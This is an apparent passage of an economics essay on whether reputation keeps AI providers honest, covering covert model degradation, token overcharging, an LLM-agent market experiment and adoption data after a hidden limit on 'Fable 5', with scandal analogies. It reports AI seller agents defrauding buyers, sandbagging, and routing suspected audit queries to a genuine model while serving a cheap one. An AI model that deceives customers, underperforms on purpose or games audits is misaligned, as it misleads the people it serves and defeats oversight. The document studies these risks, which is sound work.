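In *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, Klein and Leffler (1981) worked out when the threat of losing future sales is enough to keep a firm honest. They assume that managers care only about profit, that no court enforces promises about quality, and that every customer soon hears of any cheating. Even then, a firm will cheat if competition has driven its price down to its costs, because it has no future profit to lose. To keep it honest, customers have to pay a premium above cost, which Klein and Leffler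 liken to "protection money".

More generally, honesty pays when

saving from cheating < chance of detection × future profit lost

In the example, degrading the model for a month saves $40 per customer. Suppose the provider earns a margin of m dollars a month on each customer and interest is 1% a month. The future profit from a customer who would stay indefinitely is then worth 100 times m today. If she has a chance d of noticing the degradation and leaves when she does, honesty is more profitable when m is greater than 0.4/d. *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation* (Shapiro, 1980) derives the same kind of minimum margin, or premium, and shows that it grows when customers are slow to detect poor quality or quick to forgive it.

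| Chance of detection each month | Price needed if every customer who notices leaves | Price needed if one in five leaves |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $60.40 | $62 |
| 10% | $64 | $80 |
| 1% | $100 | $260 |

A premium of 40 cents is enough to keep the provider honest when detection is easy, but when customers have a 1% chance of noticing, the provider has to charge the full $100 that the model is worth. If most of those who notice stay anyway, no price that customers would accept is enough. The programmer in an earlier example distrusted her provider but stayed because its model was still the best, which made another hidden limit slightly more likely.

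The threat of losing customers is also weaker if they would soon leave anyway. If a tenth of them move each month to whichever company has the newest model, the expected future profit from each customer falls from 100 months of margin to about eight. With a 10% chance of detection, the price needed to deter degradation then rises from $64 to about $109, more than the model is worth. Klein and Leffler note that expected growth strengthens the threat, because a growing firm has more future sales to lose.

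They also assume that a firm caught cheating cannot start again under a new name. This is roughly true of Anthropic or OpenAI, but much less so of an unofficial reseller, which may be little more than a website. The money a firm has spent building its name gives customers some assurance, because the firm would lose that investment if it were caught cheating. A reseller has almost no such investment to lose.

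The condition applies best to deliberate cost-cutting. Concern for its reputation can't stop a provider from causing a bug it doesn't know about, although it does give the provider a reason to look for one. The condition also doesn't cover the motives that Anthropic gave, or that critics suspected, for the hidden limit on Fable 5, since none of them was to save computation. A company could rationally accept the damage to its reputation if it expected a rival's progress to cost it more than some lost subscriptions.

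### Reputations shared by a group

When customers cannot see a company's record clearly, they also judge it by the group it belongs to. Suppose that half of all cheating is discovered. If 10% of providers have cheated, a provider with no known offence has a 5% chance of having cheated. If 50% have cheated, that chance rises to 33%. Assuming that past cheats go on cheating, a customer would pay this provider about $97 in the first case and $80 in the second.

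*A Theory of Collective Reputations* (Tirole, 1993) uses this idea to explain why corruption persists. In its model, some people are always honest, some never are, and the rest weigh the gain from cheating against the harm to their reputation. Those who cheat during a period of unusual temptation damage their records, which gives them less reason to be honest later, so they keep cheating. Others cannot reliably tell newcomers from these past cheats, so newcomers gain too little from honesty and cheat as well. If the group's members change slowly enough, one such period can leave it permanently corrupt, and a short crackdown will not repair it.

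Unofficial resellers fit this model well because customers know little about any one of them. The large AI companies fit it less well because people follow their records separately. But Manoli and colleagues found that the effects of one AI's sabotage spilled over to AIs in general, which suggests that the large companies share some of their reputation too.

Tirole also considers groups that can expel members. Car buyers don't know who built their car, so they judge the manufacturer, which therefore has a reason to dismiss careless workers. A marketplace that offers models from many hosts could protect its reputation in the same way, by auditing the hosts and removing those that fail.

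### Credence goods and dishonest bills

Reputation depends on customers eventually learning what they received, which they may never do with a credence good. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, separate three ways for an expert to exploit this. Each has a counterpart in AI services:

- Undertreatment is a repair that does too little, such as a weakened answer to a hard question.
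- Overtreatment is an expensive repair where a cheap one would have worked, such as long, billable reasoning about a simple question.
- Overcharging is a bill for work that the expert did not do, such as charging for a large model after using a small one that happened to be good enough.

Customers who know more seem to fare better. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely than doctors and their families to have one of seven major operations.

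The theory predicts that competition can prevent fraud if customers have similar needs, the expert who diagnoses a problem also treats it, and customers can either verify the treatment or hold the expert liable for doing too little. For example, if a cheap repair costs a mechanic $20 and an expensive one $60, he can charge $30 and $70. He then earns $10 either way and has no reason to recommend the wrong repair. An AI provider could likewise price its small and large models to earn the same margin on each.

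But equal margins help only if the customer can verify which repair she got. Otherwise the mechanic can do the $20 repair and charge $70 for it. Most AI customers likewise cannot check which model answered. Liability is also hard to apply to an answer that is adequate but second-best, because a court would need to know what the better answer would have been.

Customers may not be able to check the bill either. Many AI services charge by the token, and the same text can be divided into tokens in several ways. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the word "Damascus", which a model might write as two tokens and a dishonest provider might report as four, so that the customer would pay twice as much for it.

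Competition can make this worse. A dishonest provider can advertise a price per token 20% lower than its rival's, report 25% more tokens, and collect the same amount for each answer. Customers who compare advertised prices will choose the dishonest provider.

Artola Velasco and colleagues then asked whether requiring providers to publish the probability of each token would help, since this would expose divisions that the model was unlikely to produce. They proved that finding the longest plausible division is computationally hard in general, but a dishonest provider can overcharge without finding it. A simple program that split some tokens and checked that the result still looked plausible could overcharge users of a small Llama model by up to 11.2%. Under stricter limits on which tokens counted as plausible, the figure fell to 1.8% and then 0.28%. The method worked only at the high randomness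 settings that people use for tasks such as creative writing.

The proposed remedy is to charge by the character, since customers can count characters. This removes the reason to misreport tokens, but a provider could still make answers longer or use a cheaper model. The research shows that providers have an opportunity and a motive to overcharge by misreporting tokens, but not that any has done so.

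### What happens when AI agents do the buying?

Companies may increasingly let AI agents choose and pay for services. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) tested how such agents handle hidden quality. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 played four sellers and four buyers. Each buyer had a problem that was equally likely to be big or small, and solving it was worth $10. A treatment that cost the seller $6 solved either kind, while one that cost the seller $2 solved only small problems. Buyers who stayed out of the market received $1.60.

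When the agents met only once and no rules limited fraud, the market collapsed, much as it does in Akerlof's model. Sellers with no stated goal always planned to give the cheap treatment and charge for the expensive one, and no buyer approached them. When sellers had to solve the buyer's problem, every buyer took part, although many sellers still overcharged.

Over 16 rounds, sellers cut their prices and most buyers entered the market, but fraud remained almost universal unless sellers were instructed to care about fairness or total welfare. Buyers looked mainly at the price and did little to punish sellers who had cheated them. Letting buyers recognise sellers from one round to the next raised the buyers' total earnings from $103 to $184 when sellers had no stated goal, but cut them from $160 to $55 when sellers were told to maximise their own profit. The buyers would have earned $102 by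 staying out of the market.

Trade was also very concentrated. When there was no stated goal and no way to recognise sellers, each active seller served about three of the four buyers on average, compared with about 1.5 in the human experiment that Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter report in *The Economics of Credence Goods*.

These results come from one model in an artificial market, and one sentence of instructions was enough to change sellers from nearly always cheating to hardly ever cheating. They still cast doubt on the idea that automated buyers will discipline providers. They also show that low prices and high participation can coexist with widespread fraud, so a growing market does not prove that customers are getting what they pay for.

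### How well does the theory fit AI services?

According to Artola Velasco and colleagues, most users cannot run large models themselves and rely on a few cloud providers, alongside a growing number of small ones with less reputation to lose. A large provider risks more future profit by cheating than a small one does. But when only two or three companies offer a model that is good enough, customers who catch one cheating have few alternatives.

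Falling prices reduce what a provider stands to lose only if its margins fall too. If its costs drop from $60 to $30 and its price from $97 to $67, it still earns $37 a month from each customer, so it loses as much as before when one leaves. If a price war pushes the price down to cost, the provider earns no margin and loses nothing when a customer leaves.

Many businesses buy from several AI companies. Splitting the work three ways cuts both each provider's future profit from the customer and its gain from cheating her to a third, so splitting alone doesn't change the condition. Using several providers helps because the customer can compare their answers and has already set up an alternative.

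The theory fits least well where a provider can lower quality for only one customer. A carmaker that switches to worse brakes puts them in thousands of cars, and a few careful drivers can expose it. *Quality-Ensuring Profits* similarly argues that a few discerning customers can be enough to keep a firm honest, because it wants to keep their business. If an AI provider degrades its model for 1,000 customers and each has a 1% chance of noticing, somebody will almost certainly notice. If it degrades the model for one customer, the chance is only 1%, and lower still if it chooses someone who is unlikely to check.

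Whether this is profitable depends on how many customers leave after she notices. At a price of $97, the future profit from one customer is worth $3,700. If only she leaves, the provider's expected loss is 1% of that, or $37, which is less than the $40 it saves. If her complaint also drives away ten others, the expected loss rises to $407 and cheating is unprofitable. So reputation can protect even an isolated customer, but only if other people believe her. They often have little reason to believe her, because one user's evidence of degradation is usually weak.

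### What should happen after a scandal?

The theories make different predictions, depending on whether customers blame the whole industry or only the company that they caught.

| | Customers suspect all providers | Customers judge each provider separately |
|---|---|---|
| Prices | Fall for honest and dishonest providers | Fall for the exposed provider, hold or rise for trusted rivals |
| Concentration | Honest providers with high costs leave | Sales move to trusted providers |
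| Certification | Honest providers have much more reason to seek it | Mostly useful to newcomers and the exposed provider |
| Self-hosting | Rises among customers of every provider | Rises mainly among the exposed provider's customers |

Sales and prices at rival companies are the best way to tell whether customers suspect every company after a scandal or judge each one separately. If they suspect every company, a scandal at Anthropic should hurt OpenAI too, but if they judge each one separately, OpenAI should gain.

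The effect on market concentration depends on which firms are exposed. A scandal among resellers should send customers back to the few official providers, but one at the largest provider could spread its customers among its rivals. Over time, reputation tends to favour large firms. Rogerson (1983), in *Reputation and Product Quality*, finds that high-quality firms end up with more customers because fewer leave dissatisfied and word of mouth brings in others. Rasmusen (2012) shows that a firm with a monopoly on one product can use its reputation for that product to win the market for another. Akerlof warned that institutions that protect buyers from lemons can also concentrate power.

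In the first example, a certificate that proved full quality would let an honest provider charge $100. The certificate would be worth $3 a month per customer when people believe that 5% of models are degraded and $18 when they believe that 30% are, so a scandal should greatly increase providers' interest in attested hardware and outside audits. A minimum standard could also lower the premium customers pay, because it limits how much a provider can save by cheating. If no provider could spend less than $40 on a model, degrading it would save $20 instead of $40 and the premium would halve. However, Shapiro (1983) points out in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations* that the best standard generally bans some cheap products that people would have been happy to buy.

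Self-hosting means running a model on computers that the customer controls. Suppose a firm can run an openly available model worth $90 a month at a total cost of $70, for a gain of $20. A hosted model priced at $70 offers an expected gain of $27 before the scandal and $12 after it, so the firm should switch to self-hosting after the scandal. To keep the firm, the provider would have to cut its price to about $62. With only a $2 margin left, the provider would have enough reason to stay honest only if customers had at least a 20% chance each month of catching it. Cutting the price to win back suspicious customers can therefore give them more reason to distrust the provider.

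Self-hosting prevents a provider from secretly changing or replacing the model, but it would not protect the firm from sandbagging, which can happen on any computer.

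## How have AI buyers and sellers responded so far?

The theory predicts that after a scandal, customers will pay less, move to a trusted rival or run their own models. The best public record of what American firms did in 2026 comes from Ramp, which issues corporate cards and pays bills for more than 85,000 US businesses. The share of those businesses paying Anthropic rose every month from January to October, including the spring, when Claude Code was getting worse, and June, when users learned of Fable 5's hidden limit.

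### What Ramp counts

Ramp counts a firm as an AI adopter if it made any payment for an AI product during the month (Benaich, 2026, *AI adoption in 2026*). A firm that cuts its spending on Claude from $10,000 to $20 still counts, and so does one that pays for subscriptions nobody uses. Ramp's index also misses free tools and AI features built into other software (FRED Blog, 2026, *Which businesses are using AI technology?*). Large companies often buy models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft (Marshall, 2026, *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*), so Ramp sees less of their AI spending.

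The monthly count also lags behind cancellations. A firm that paid its bill on 5 June, read about the hidden limit on 10 June and cancelled the next day would still count as an Anthropic customer for June. Such cancellations could not fully show up in the data until July.

### Adoption from March to October

The complaints about Claude Code began in March. That month, business adoption of Anthropic rose from 24.4% to 30.6%, its largest monthly gain in three years of data, according to Ramp's *As AI adoption crosses 50%, the tokenmaxxing economy splits off and up* (2026). In April, it rose to 34.4%, while OpenAI's fell to 32.3%. Ramp reported the April result in *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* (2026), where it also warned that "Claude has gotten worse", citing outages, usage limits and growing dissatisfaction with results.

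The next edition put Anthropic at 41% and OpenAI at 39.5%, but much of that jump came from a change of method. Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* says that the company had improved how it tracks payments to AI vendors. It reports that Anthropic rose 2.5 points from April and OpenAI fell 0.1, so the revised April levels must be about 38.5% and 39.6%. OpenAI was therefore probably still ahead in April on the new method. Anthropic's comparable gain from April to June was about four points, whereas comparing June's figure with the April figure as first published would give eight.

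The June figures come from Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026). The July and August figures come from Ramp Economics Lab's *Cracks in the AI thesis* and Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026). The September figures come from SaaStr's *The Top 1% of AI Spenders Stalled in Q3* (2026), and the October figures come from the newest edition, *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, by Ramp's lead economist, Kharazian (2026).

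| 2026 | Businesses paying Anthropic | Change (points) | Businesses paying OpenAI | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | 41.0% | +2.5 | 39.5% | −0.1 |
| June | 42.4% | +1.4 | 39.5% | −0.1 |
| July | 43.5% | +1.1 | 39.7% | +0.2 |
| August | 43.8% | +0.3 | 39.8% | +0.1 |
| September | 43.8% | +0.3 | 40.6% | +1.1 |
| October | 44.8% | +1.1 | 40.6% | 0.0 |

(Ramp revises earlier months as more payments arrive, so the changes do not always match the levels.)

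The two companies' shares did not fall together in June or July, and OpenAI did not gain at Anthropic's expense, so neither pattern that the theory predicts appeared. If a tenth of Anthropic's customers had left over the hidden limit, its share would have dropped by about four points unless an exceptionally large number of new customers had offset the loss.

There could still have been a smaller reaction. Anthropic gained 1.1 points less in June than in May, equivalent to losing an extra 2.7% of its customers. But its growth had been slowing since March, and the US government took Fable 5 offline for more than half of June. A Financial Times report, *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users*, says that Anthropic's revenue growth slowed that month, largely because of the government's order, and has since rebounded. It also says that OpenAI's annualised revenue rose by 35% in part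 of the third quarter, and attributes the rise to the launch of GPT 5.6, which cost much less than Fable 5.

### Could the targeted researchers have left unnoticed?

Anthropic expected the hidden limit to affect fewer than 0.1% of organisations. In June, about 30,000 businesses in Ramp's sample paid Anthropic, so 0.1% would be about 30 firms. If all 30 had left, Anthropic's share would have fallen by 0.04 points, too little to notice in any month in the table.

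Spending figures should be more sensitive, because 1% of firms account for 80% of business spending on OpenAI and Anthropic. SaaStr reports that the top 1% of AI spenders cut their spending per employee by 13% in August, then reversed most of that cut in September. In October, according to Kharazian, they spent more than ever. Such a brief drop in August does not look like customers leaving over something that happened in June. Ramp offered summer holidays and falling prices as explanations. The figures also cover spending on all AI companies, so they can't show whether anyone left Anthropic in particular.

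Public code gives a rough view of technical users. Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) counts pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) on GitHub that carry a coding agent's mark. Claude Code's weekly count roughly tripled between spring and August, to 514,000, while the count for OpenAI's Codex stayed fairly flat. Of the agents' work that Amplifying sampled and could classify, 38% was in AI and machine-learning projects.

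So programmers in general did not abandon Claude Code, and many of those who kept using it work on AI. But most AI projects probably build applications on existing models, which the limit was not meant to affect, and companies that develop frontier models train them in private. A few hundred angry researchers could have left without changing any of these numbers. To find out whether they did, someone would need records from the affected teams showing which model they used for which tasks before and after 9 June.

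### Why did Fable 5 sell slowly?

Fable 5, the model with the hidden limit, sold less than expected. Ramp Economics Lab called it the best model ever to reach the market, but in its first month back on sale it made up only 6% of the tokens businesses bought from Anthropic and 11.4% of their spending there. OpenAI's flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, made up 25% of the tokens these businesses bought from OpenAI and 23% of their spending there. Fortune (2026) reported that Fable 5's share of spending had stalled at about 11% by late August.

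Ramp blames the price. Its figures imply that businesses paid about twice as much per token for Fable 5 as for Anthropic's other models. Anthropic released the cheaper Opus 5 in late July, and the Financial Times reports that Opus 5 soon passed Fable 5 in business spending. This supports Ramp's explanation, because a firm that had stopped trusting Anthropic would gain little by moving to another Anthropic model.

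Distrust limited to Fable 5 could produce the same pattern, as could annoyance with its filters. Data retention was another obstacle. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* warned that companies whose agreements barred Anthropic from keeping their data would lose that protection for anything they sent to the model. These explanations can all be partly true, but price explains the most with the fewest assumptions, because businesses were economising on other models too. In September, Ramp reported that some had set cheaper models as the company-wide default.

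The theory also predicts that prices fall when buyers suspect hidden defects. The average price that businesses on Ramp paid per million tokens fell from $1.15 in March to $0.68 in early September. But this drop is weak evidence about trust, because both OpenAI and Anthropic cut their prices and the average also falls when customers choose cheaper models.

### Cancellations and second suppliers

About 4% of businesses cancelled each month at both Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month*, which covers January 2026. At that rate, 39% of customers would leave within a year. Sellers also have less to lose when a customer leaves, because each customer's future business is worth about 19 months of margin instead of the 100 in the earlier example. The 4% rate predates both of the year's Claude episodes, so it doesn't measure the reaction to them, but it is a baseline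 for judging later cancellations.

Most firms that adopted Claude added it to the AI tools they already had. In January, 79% of Anthropic's customers also paid OpenAI, and 16% of all businesses paid both, up from 8% a year earlier. By May, Ramp's *The AI race has a new frontrunner but no clear winner* (2026) reported that 52% of firms that used either company used both. Combined with the April adoption figures, this implies that about 23% of all businesses paid both, and that the share of Anthropic's customers who also paid OpenAI had fallen to about two thirds, so a growing minority were using Claude without OpenAI.

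The same report found that 43% of Anthropic's customers had switched from another AI vendor. This seems to conflict with Ramp's conclusion in January that firms were not leaving OpenAI for Anthropic. Some may have switched from smaller vendors, and others may have switched later, when OpenAI's share was falling. Either way, firms can switch vendors. Ramp describes customers turning against OpenAI or Anthropic over policy positions, product updates and billing changes, so a vendor's conduct does drive some customers away.

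There is less reason to think that distrust of hidden degradation made firms buy from two companies, because the overlap in customers had doubled before the 2026 episodes and Ramp attributes it to different teams preferring different tools. In the survey that Marshall describes, 28% of 169 respondents said that their main concern about letting a model provider coordinate their AI agents was inflexibility across models and tools, and 16% named dependence on one vendor. Anthropic was apparently still attracting interest in August. Of 121 companies that named platforms they might adopt, add or move to, 36 named Anthropic's, which only 45 companies in the survey already used.

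Sellers have responded by trying to keep customers from leaving. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that many of Anthropic's contracts let customers cut their use or leave with little or no notice. The company has been offering lower prices to customers who sign multi-year contracts with a minimum spend they can't cancel. In June it had about $10.8 billion of contracted future revenue, less than it earned in the third quarter. These contracts protect Anthropic against a fall in demand, but customers who sign them can no longer punish the company by leaving, which removes one reason for it to keep quality high.

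### Are firms moving to open models?

Businesses worried that a provider is secretly changing its model can switch to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Ramp estimates the use of open-weight models from payments to platforms that serve many models, including open and Chinese ones. Among businesses that pay for AI, 4.5% used such a platform in January, 5.8% in June, 6.1% in July and 6.4% in August. The share rose by about 0.26 points a month before the Fable 5 episode and about 0.3 points a month after it. If distrust had driven firms to open models, the increase should have sped up more.

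The platforms also sell access to closed models, so Ramp thinks these figures overstate how many firms use open models. But a firm can run an open model on its own computers without paying a platform.

Very few firms used the platforms to avoid the big American companies. In June, 96.4% of platform users also paid OpenAI or Anthropic, and only about two in every 1,000 AI-buying firms used a platform and paid neither company. Platform users spent a median of $248 per employee, compared with $10.59 for all firms that pay for AI.

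Cost explains the growing use of open models better than distrust does. A week before Fable 5 came out, Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) quoted a chief executive who said some open models were "as good without the price tag". Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), a report by an investor in Anthropic, found that open models' share of business usage rose from 11% to 19% in a year, but their share of spending was only 4%. If both shares cover the same firms, a unit of usage cost less than a fifth as much on an open model as on a closed one. The Chinese company DeepSeek appeared twice on Ramp's list of fast-growing vendors in October, which Kharazian's *AI spend is being pulled in two different directions* (2026) attributed to cheap models.

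The government's order may have given foreign customers a separate reason to switch models. Fortune (2026) suggested in June that they might gradually move to models from their own countries, since Washington had shown that it could cut off their access overnight. Ramp's index covers only American businesses, so it would not include any such shift.

Moving to an open model doesn't always solve the problem either. A firm that rents one from a cheap host has to trust that host instead, and the tests of Llama services showed that hosted copies can differ from the original.

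### Who checks AI services now?

Some shared checks now save customers from each running their own. Most predate Fable 5, so they respond to earlier problems. After Anthropic's bugs of 2025, MarginLab, an independent group, began running Claude Code on a fixed set of programming tasks every day and publishing the results. A tracker that ran 50 tasks a day would need about 22 days of results both before and after a change to reliably detect a fall in the success rate from 80% to 75%, or somewhat fewer if it repeated the same tasks. It would therefore be better at detecting a problem like the spring's lower effort setting, which lasted five weeks, than a four-day mistake.

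Makers of open models have a reason to check the companies that host them, because a bad host makes the model look bad. Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, publishes a tool that compares hosts' tool calls with those from its own service. OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many hosts, offers a setting called Exacto that favours hosts with a good record on tool calls. Neither check covers a closed model sold by its own maker.

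API customers can often request a dated version of a model so that an update does not change their results without warning. But the instructions, filters and servers around that version can still change. Anthropic's routing bug in 2025 affected people who had requested the right model, and Fable 5's limit could work by altering the request. In service agreements, sellers commonly promise that a system will be available but make no promise about the quality of its answers.

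Formal certification is common but mostly covers risks other than covert degradation. Amplifying found that 11 of 13 coding agents with published business profiles had a SOC 2 report, in which an outside auditor examines a company's controls, chiefly over the security of customers' data. Only three of the 13 let customers run the product on their own systems or in a private cloud. An auditor can confirm that a provider protects its customers' code without checking whether the model performed as well as it could.

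### Why can adoption grow while trust falls?

Anthropic's share grew because firms that had not been paying it started to. Habit may keep existing customers from leaving, but it cannot explain this growth. Ramp's *Business Spending Report Spring 2026* (2026) found that Claude had become the most popular choice among first-time AI buyers.

About two thirds of Anthropic's customers were also paying OpenAI in the spring, so most were not stuck with Anthropic. But they may have lacked an alternative they considered more honest. OpenAI's customers had their own complaints about quality, and none of the leading closed models came with proof that it always gave its best answers. A customer who thinks any provider might withhold its best answers has no reason to give up the model she likes best.

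The simplest explanation is that Claude remained good enough to be worth buying. This fits the experiments in which people's use of an AI system depended more on how capable they thought it was than on how ethical they thought it was. Ramp's data are consistent with this explanation but can't confirm it, because they show what firms paid for but not why. Most customers may never have lost trust, which would fit the data equally well. Many of the firms that signed up in June had probably not heard of the hidden limit, or had heard that it affected three requests in 10,000 and assumed it wouldn't affect theirs.

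## How did trust and sales recover after similar scandals?

Ramp's figures cover only a few months after users learned of Fable 5's hidden limit, but scandals in other industries have longer histories. Economists have also studied some of them with comparison groups, which makes it easier to separate a scandal's effect from other changes at the time.

### Apple's slowed iPhones

The closest match to Fable 5 is an iPhone update that Apple released in January 2017. Some iPhones had been shutting down without warning because their old batteries could not always supply enough current when the processor was working hard. To prevent this, the update slowed the processor in phones with worn batteries. Apple told journalists that shutdowns had become much rarer but did not tell owners that their phones were now slower.

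iPhone owners learned of the slowdown in December 2017, after a Reddit user reported that his iPhone 6s had sped up when he replaced the battery. John Poole, whose company makes the speed test Geekbench, then examined scores uploaded by owners of the same model. Most scores had clustered around a single value before the software update, but new clusters appeared at lower values afterward, which suggested that software was slowing some phones. Apple confirmed this two days after Poole published his charts.

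On 28 December, Apple apologised and cut the price of a replacement battery from $79 to $29 for a year. A March 2018 update let owners see the condition of their battery and turn off the slowing. After the Fable 5 backlash, Anthropic also made its limit visible, but it gave users no way to switch it off.

The legal consequences took longer. In 2020, Apple agreed to pay up to $500 million to settle an American class action, at about $25 per phone, and another $113 million to settle with a group of states. France's consumer authority fined Apple €25 million for failing to inform customers.

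Apple's iPhone unit sales hardly changed at first. According to its annual reports, it sold 217.7 million iPhones in the year to September 2018, compared with 216.8 million the year before, and more expensive models raised its iPhone revenue by 18%. Then iPhone revenue fell by 15% in the last quarter of 2018. In a letter to investors, chief executive Tim Cook mainly blamed weak demand in China, but he also listed cheap battery replacements among the reasons people were keeping their old phones.

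Cook reportedly told staff that Apple had replaced about 11 million batteries under the offer, instead of the usual one or two million. Even if every extra replacement had prevented a phone sale, Apple would have lost only 4% to 5% of a year's sales. The real loss was probably much smaller, because many of those owners would have kept their phones anyway. Any lost sales are also weak evidence of lost trust, since someone may choose a $29 battery over a new phone just to save money.

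Without a comparison group, we can't tell whether Apple would have sold more phones had the scandal not happened. iPhone owners also had reasons to stay that AI users mostly lack. Their apps and accessories worked only with Apple's products, and someone who was angry in December 2017 might not have needed a new phone for another two years. AI subscribers can usually cancel within a month, so similar anger should affect sales sooner.

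iPhone owners could also check that the repair had worked by running a speed test before and after replacing the battery. Users of Fable 5 could see when the visible safeguard acted, but had no similar way to check whether the hidden one had been removed.

### Facebook after Cambridge Analytica

Facebook is the clearest case of users staying despite their anger. In March 2018, newspapers reported that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained the data of tens of millions of Facebook users without their consent. In surveys by the Ponemon Institute, which studies privacy, the share of American users who believed Facebook was committed to protecting their privacy fell from 79% in 2017 to 27% soon after the news.

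Facebook usage barely changed in 2018. According to its quarterly reports, Facebook had 184 million daily users in the United States and Canada at the end of 2017, 185 million in each of the next three quarters, and 186 million at the end of 2018. In Europe, the number fell from 282 million to 278 million between the first and third quarters of 2018, then returned to 282 million. Facebook attributed the European dip to new EU privacy rules, which took effect that May.

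These daily totals can fail to show a milder reaction. In mid-2018, the American polling organisation Pew Research Center found that 42% of adult users had taken a break from Facebook of several weeks or more in the past year. If each break lasted four weeks and the breaks were spread evenly over the year, only about 3% of users would have been away on any given day. Some of the breaks also came before the scandal. The totals also count anyone who logs in, even if they post less than before.

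Facebook's figures probably understate how readily people would leave an AI provider that had secretly given them worse answers. People who left Facebook lost touch with friends who stayed, which is not a problem when switching from Claude to ChatGPT. The data misuse also did not make Facebook work any worse. Still, the figures show that reported trust can collapse without a measurable fall in use.

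### Volkswagen and its neighbours

In September 2015, American regulators accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test and fully controlled pollution only during the test. A reseller uses the same trick when it sends suspected audit questions to the genuine model and everything else to a cheap one. But Volkswagen's cars drove well, and their pollution mostly harmed people other than their owners. Buyers who turned away from Volkswagen were probably reacting to the dishonesty, the pollution or a likely fall in resale value.

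The scandal also hurt companies that regulators had not accused. *Firms and Collective Reputation* (Bachmann, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2023) estimates that the scandal lowered the value consumers placed on the other German manufacturers' vehicles by an average of $2,057 and cut those manufacturers' annual sales by 34.6%. The study combined a statistical model of what car buyers want with a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in an unaffected group over the same period.

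That second figure compares actual sales with an estimate of what the companies would have sold without the scandal, so it depends on the statistical model used. Recorded sales fell much less. BMW's American sales, for example, dropped by about a tenth in 2016. The direction of the effect is more certain than its size, and that direction supports the idea that companies can share a reputation even when customers know their names.

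*Sorting on the Used-Car Market After the Volkswagen Emission Scandal* (Strittmatter and Lechner, 2019) examined advertisements on an online platform that covered about half of Germany's used-car market, according to the paper's 2017 version. After the scandal, owners offered more Volkswagen diesels for sale, and the increase was larger for cars that were more likely to contain the emissions-cheating software. Asking prices fell for the cars most likely to have it.

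Akerlof's lemons model would instead predict a fall in supply, because owners of good cars should keep them when buyers become suspicious. But this scandal had revealed the hidden quality, so Strittmatter and Lechner explain the result as sorting, in which owners who minded the pollution sold their cars to buyers who minded it less.

*The Impact of Environmental Fraud on the Used Car Market*, by Ater and Yoseph, found that sales of the manipulated cars in Israel fell by 18% and their resale prices by 6%. The fall in sales was concentrated among private sellers. Ater and Yoseph suggest that buyers were willing to pay less and that adverse selection may have played a part. Adverse selection is plausible because a buyer may wonder why a private owner is selling, while a dealer has a reputation to protect. The fall in sales is compatible with the increase in cars offered for sale, although that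 increase was found in a different country.

Both mechanisms could operate in AI services. If a provider labels its restricted answers, users who don't need help with frontier research can stay and those who do can leave, which resembles the sorting in Germany. If the provider doesn't label them, all users have to wonder whether the answers they get are restricted.

Volkswagen took several years to recover in the United States. The brand's American sales grew 5.2% in 2017, but this was not a full recovery. *Mistrust and Long-term Impacts of Quality Shock* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2023), a paper mainly about Chinese milk, says that Volkswagen had bounced back by 2017, but it gives the 5.2% as a rise in market share rather than sales.

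By the company's own count, the Volkswagen brand sold about 367,000 cars in America in 2014, 323,000 in 2016, 340,000 in 2017 and 363,000 in 2019. The 12% drop from 2014 to 2016 overstates the loss of trust, because Volkswagen had stopped selling new diesels in America, where they had made up roughly a fifth of its sales. Worldwide, the Volkswagen group sold more vehicles in 2016 than in 2014.

### Madoff and the advisers who had done nothing wrong

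Bernard Madoff's investment firm was a Ponzi scheme, which pays existing clients with money from new ones. When it collapsed in December 2008, many people who had never invested with him withdrew their money from other advisers. In *Trust Busting*, Gurun, Stoffman and Yonker (2018) measured these withdrawals by finding out where Madoff's victims lived, using a court list of his clients that had 10,276 names after cleaning. They followed 3,951 American investment advisers from 2006 to 2010 and left out every firm alleged to have invested with Madoff, so the remaining advisers' clients had little reason to leave except a new fear of fraud.

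Advisers lost an extra 4.9% of the assets they managed if their clients lived in states with one standard deviation more victims per person. Gurun and colleagues estimate that clients withdrew about $363 billion in total, which is roughly 5% of the assets managed by advisers in the sample and more than 20 times the $17 billion that a court ordered in restitution. About $97 billion of the withdrawn money went into bank deposits. The same difference in victims per person raised an adviser's chance of going out of business in 2009 or 2010 from 2.7% to 3.9%.

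The result held when the researchers compared areas with similar ages and wealth. Without that comparison, the financial crisis could have explained the result, since Madoff's victims were older and richer than average and might have reacted to the crisis differently. Exposure to Madoff's victims had also made no such difference in earlier years, including after the technology crash of 2000. The $363 billion estimate is less certain than the comparison between advisers, because the researchers assumed that clients in places without victims did not react at all. If they did, the true total was larger.

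The money did not return to the exposed advisers, who received no unusual inflows as markets recovered, even four years after the fraud came to light. Nothing forces a client who has moved her savings to a bank to reconsider, and she has to trust an adviser again before she returns.

Clients distrusted some advisers more than others. Advisers who ran private funds, as Madoff did, were affected nearly three times as much as those who did not. Advisers who also offered financial planning, which involves getting to know a client, avoided about three quarters of the effect.

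Clients seem to have paid less attention to whether an adviser could steal from them. An adviser with custody of a client's money can move it in and out of the client's account, which makes theft much easier. Yet advisers with custody did not lose significantly more business than others. Gurun and colleagues suggest that clients may not have understood why custody mattered. An AI provider that adopts attested hardware could face a similar problem if its customers do not know what the hardware proves.

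### Chinese milk, at home and abroad

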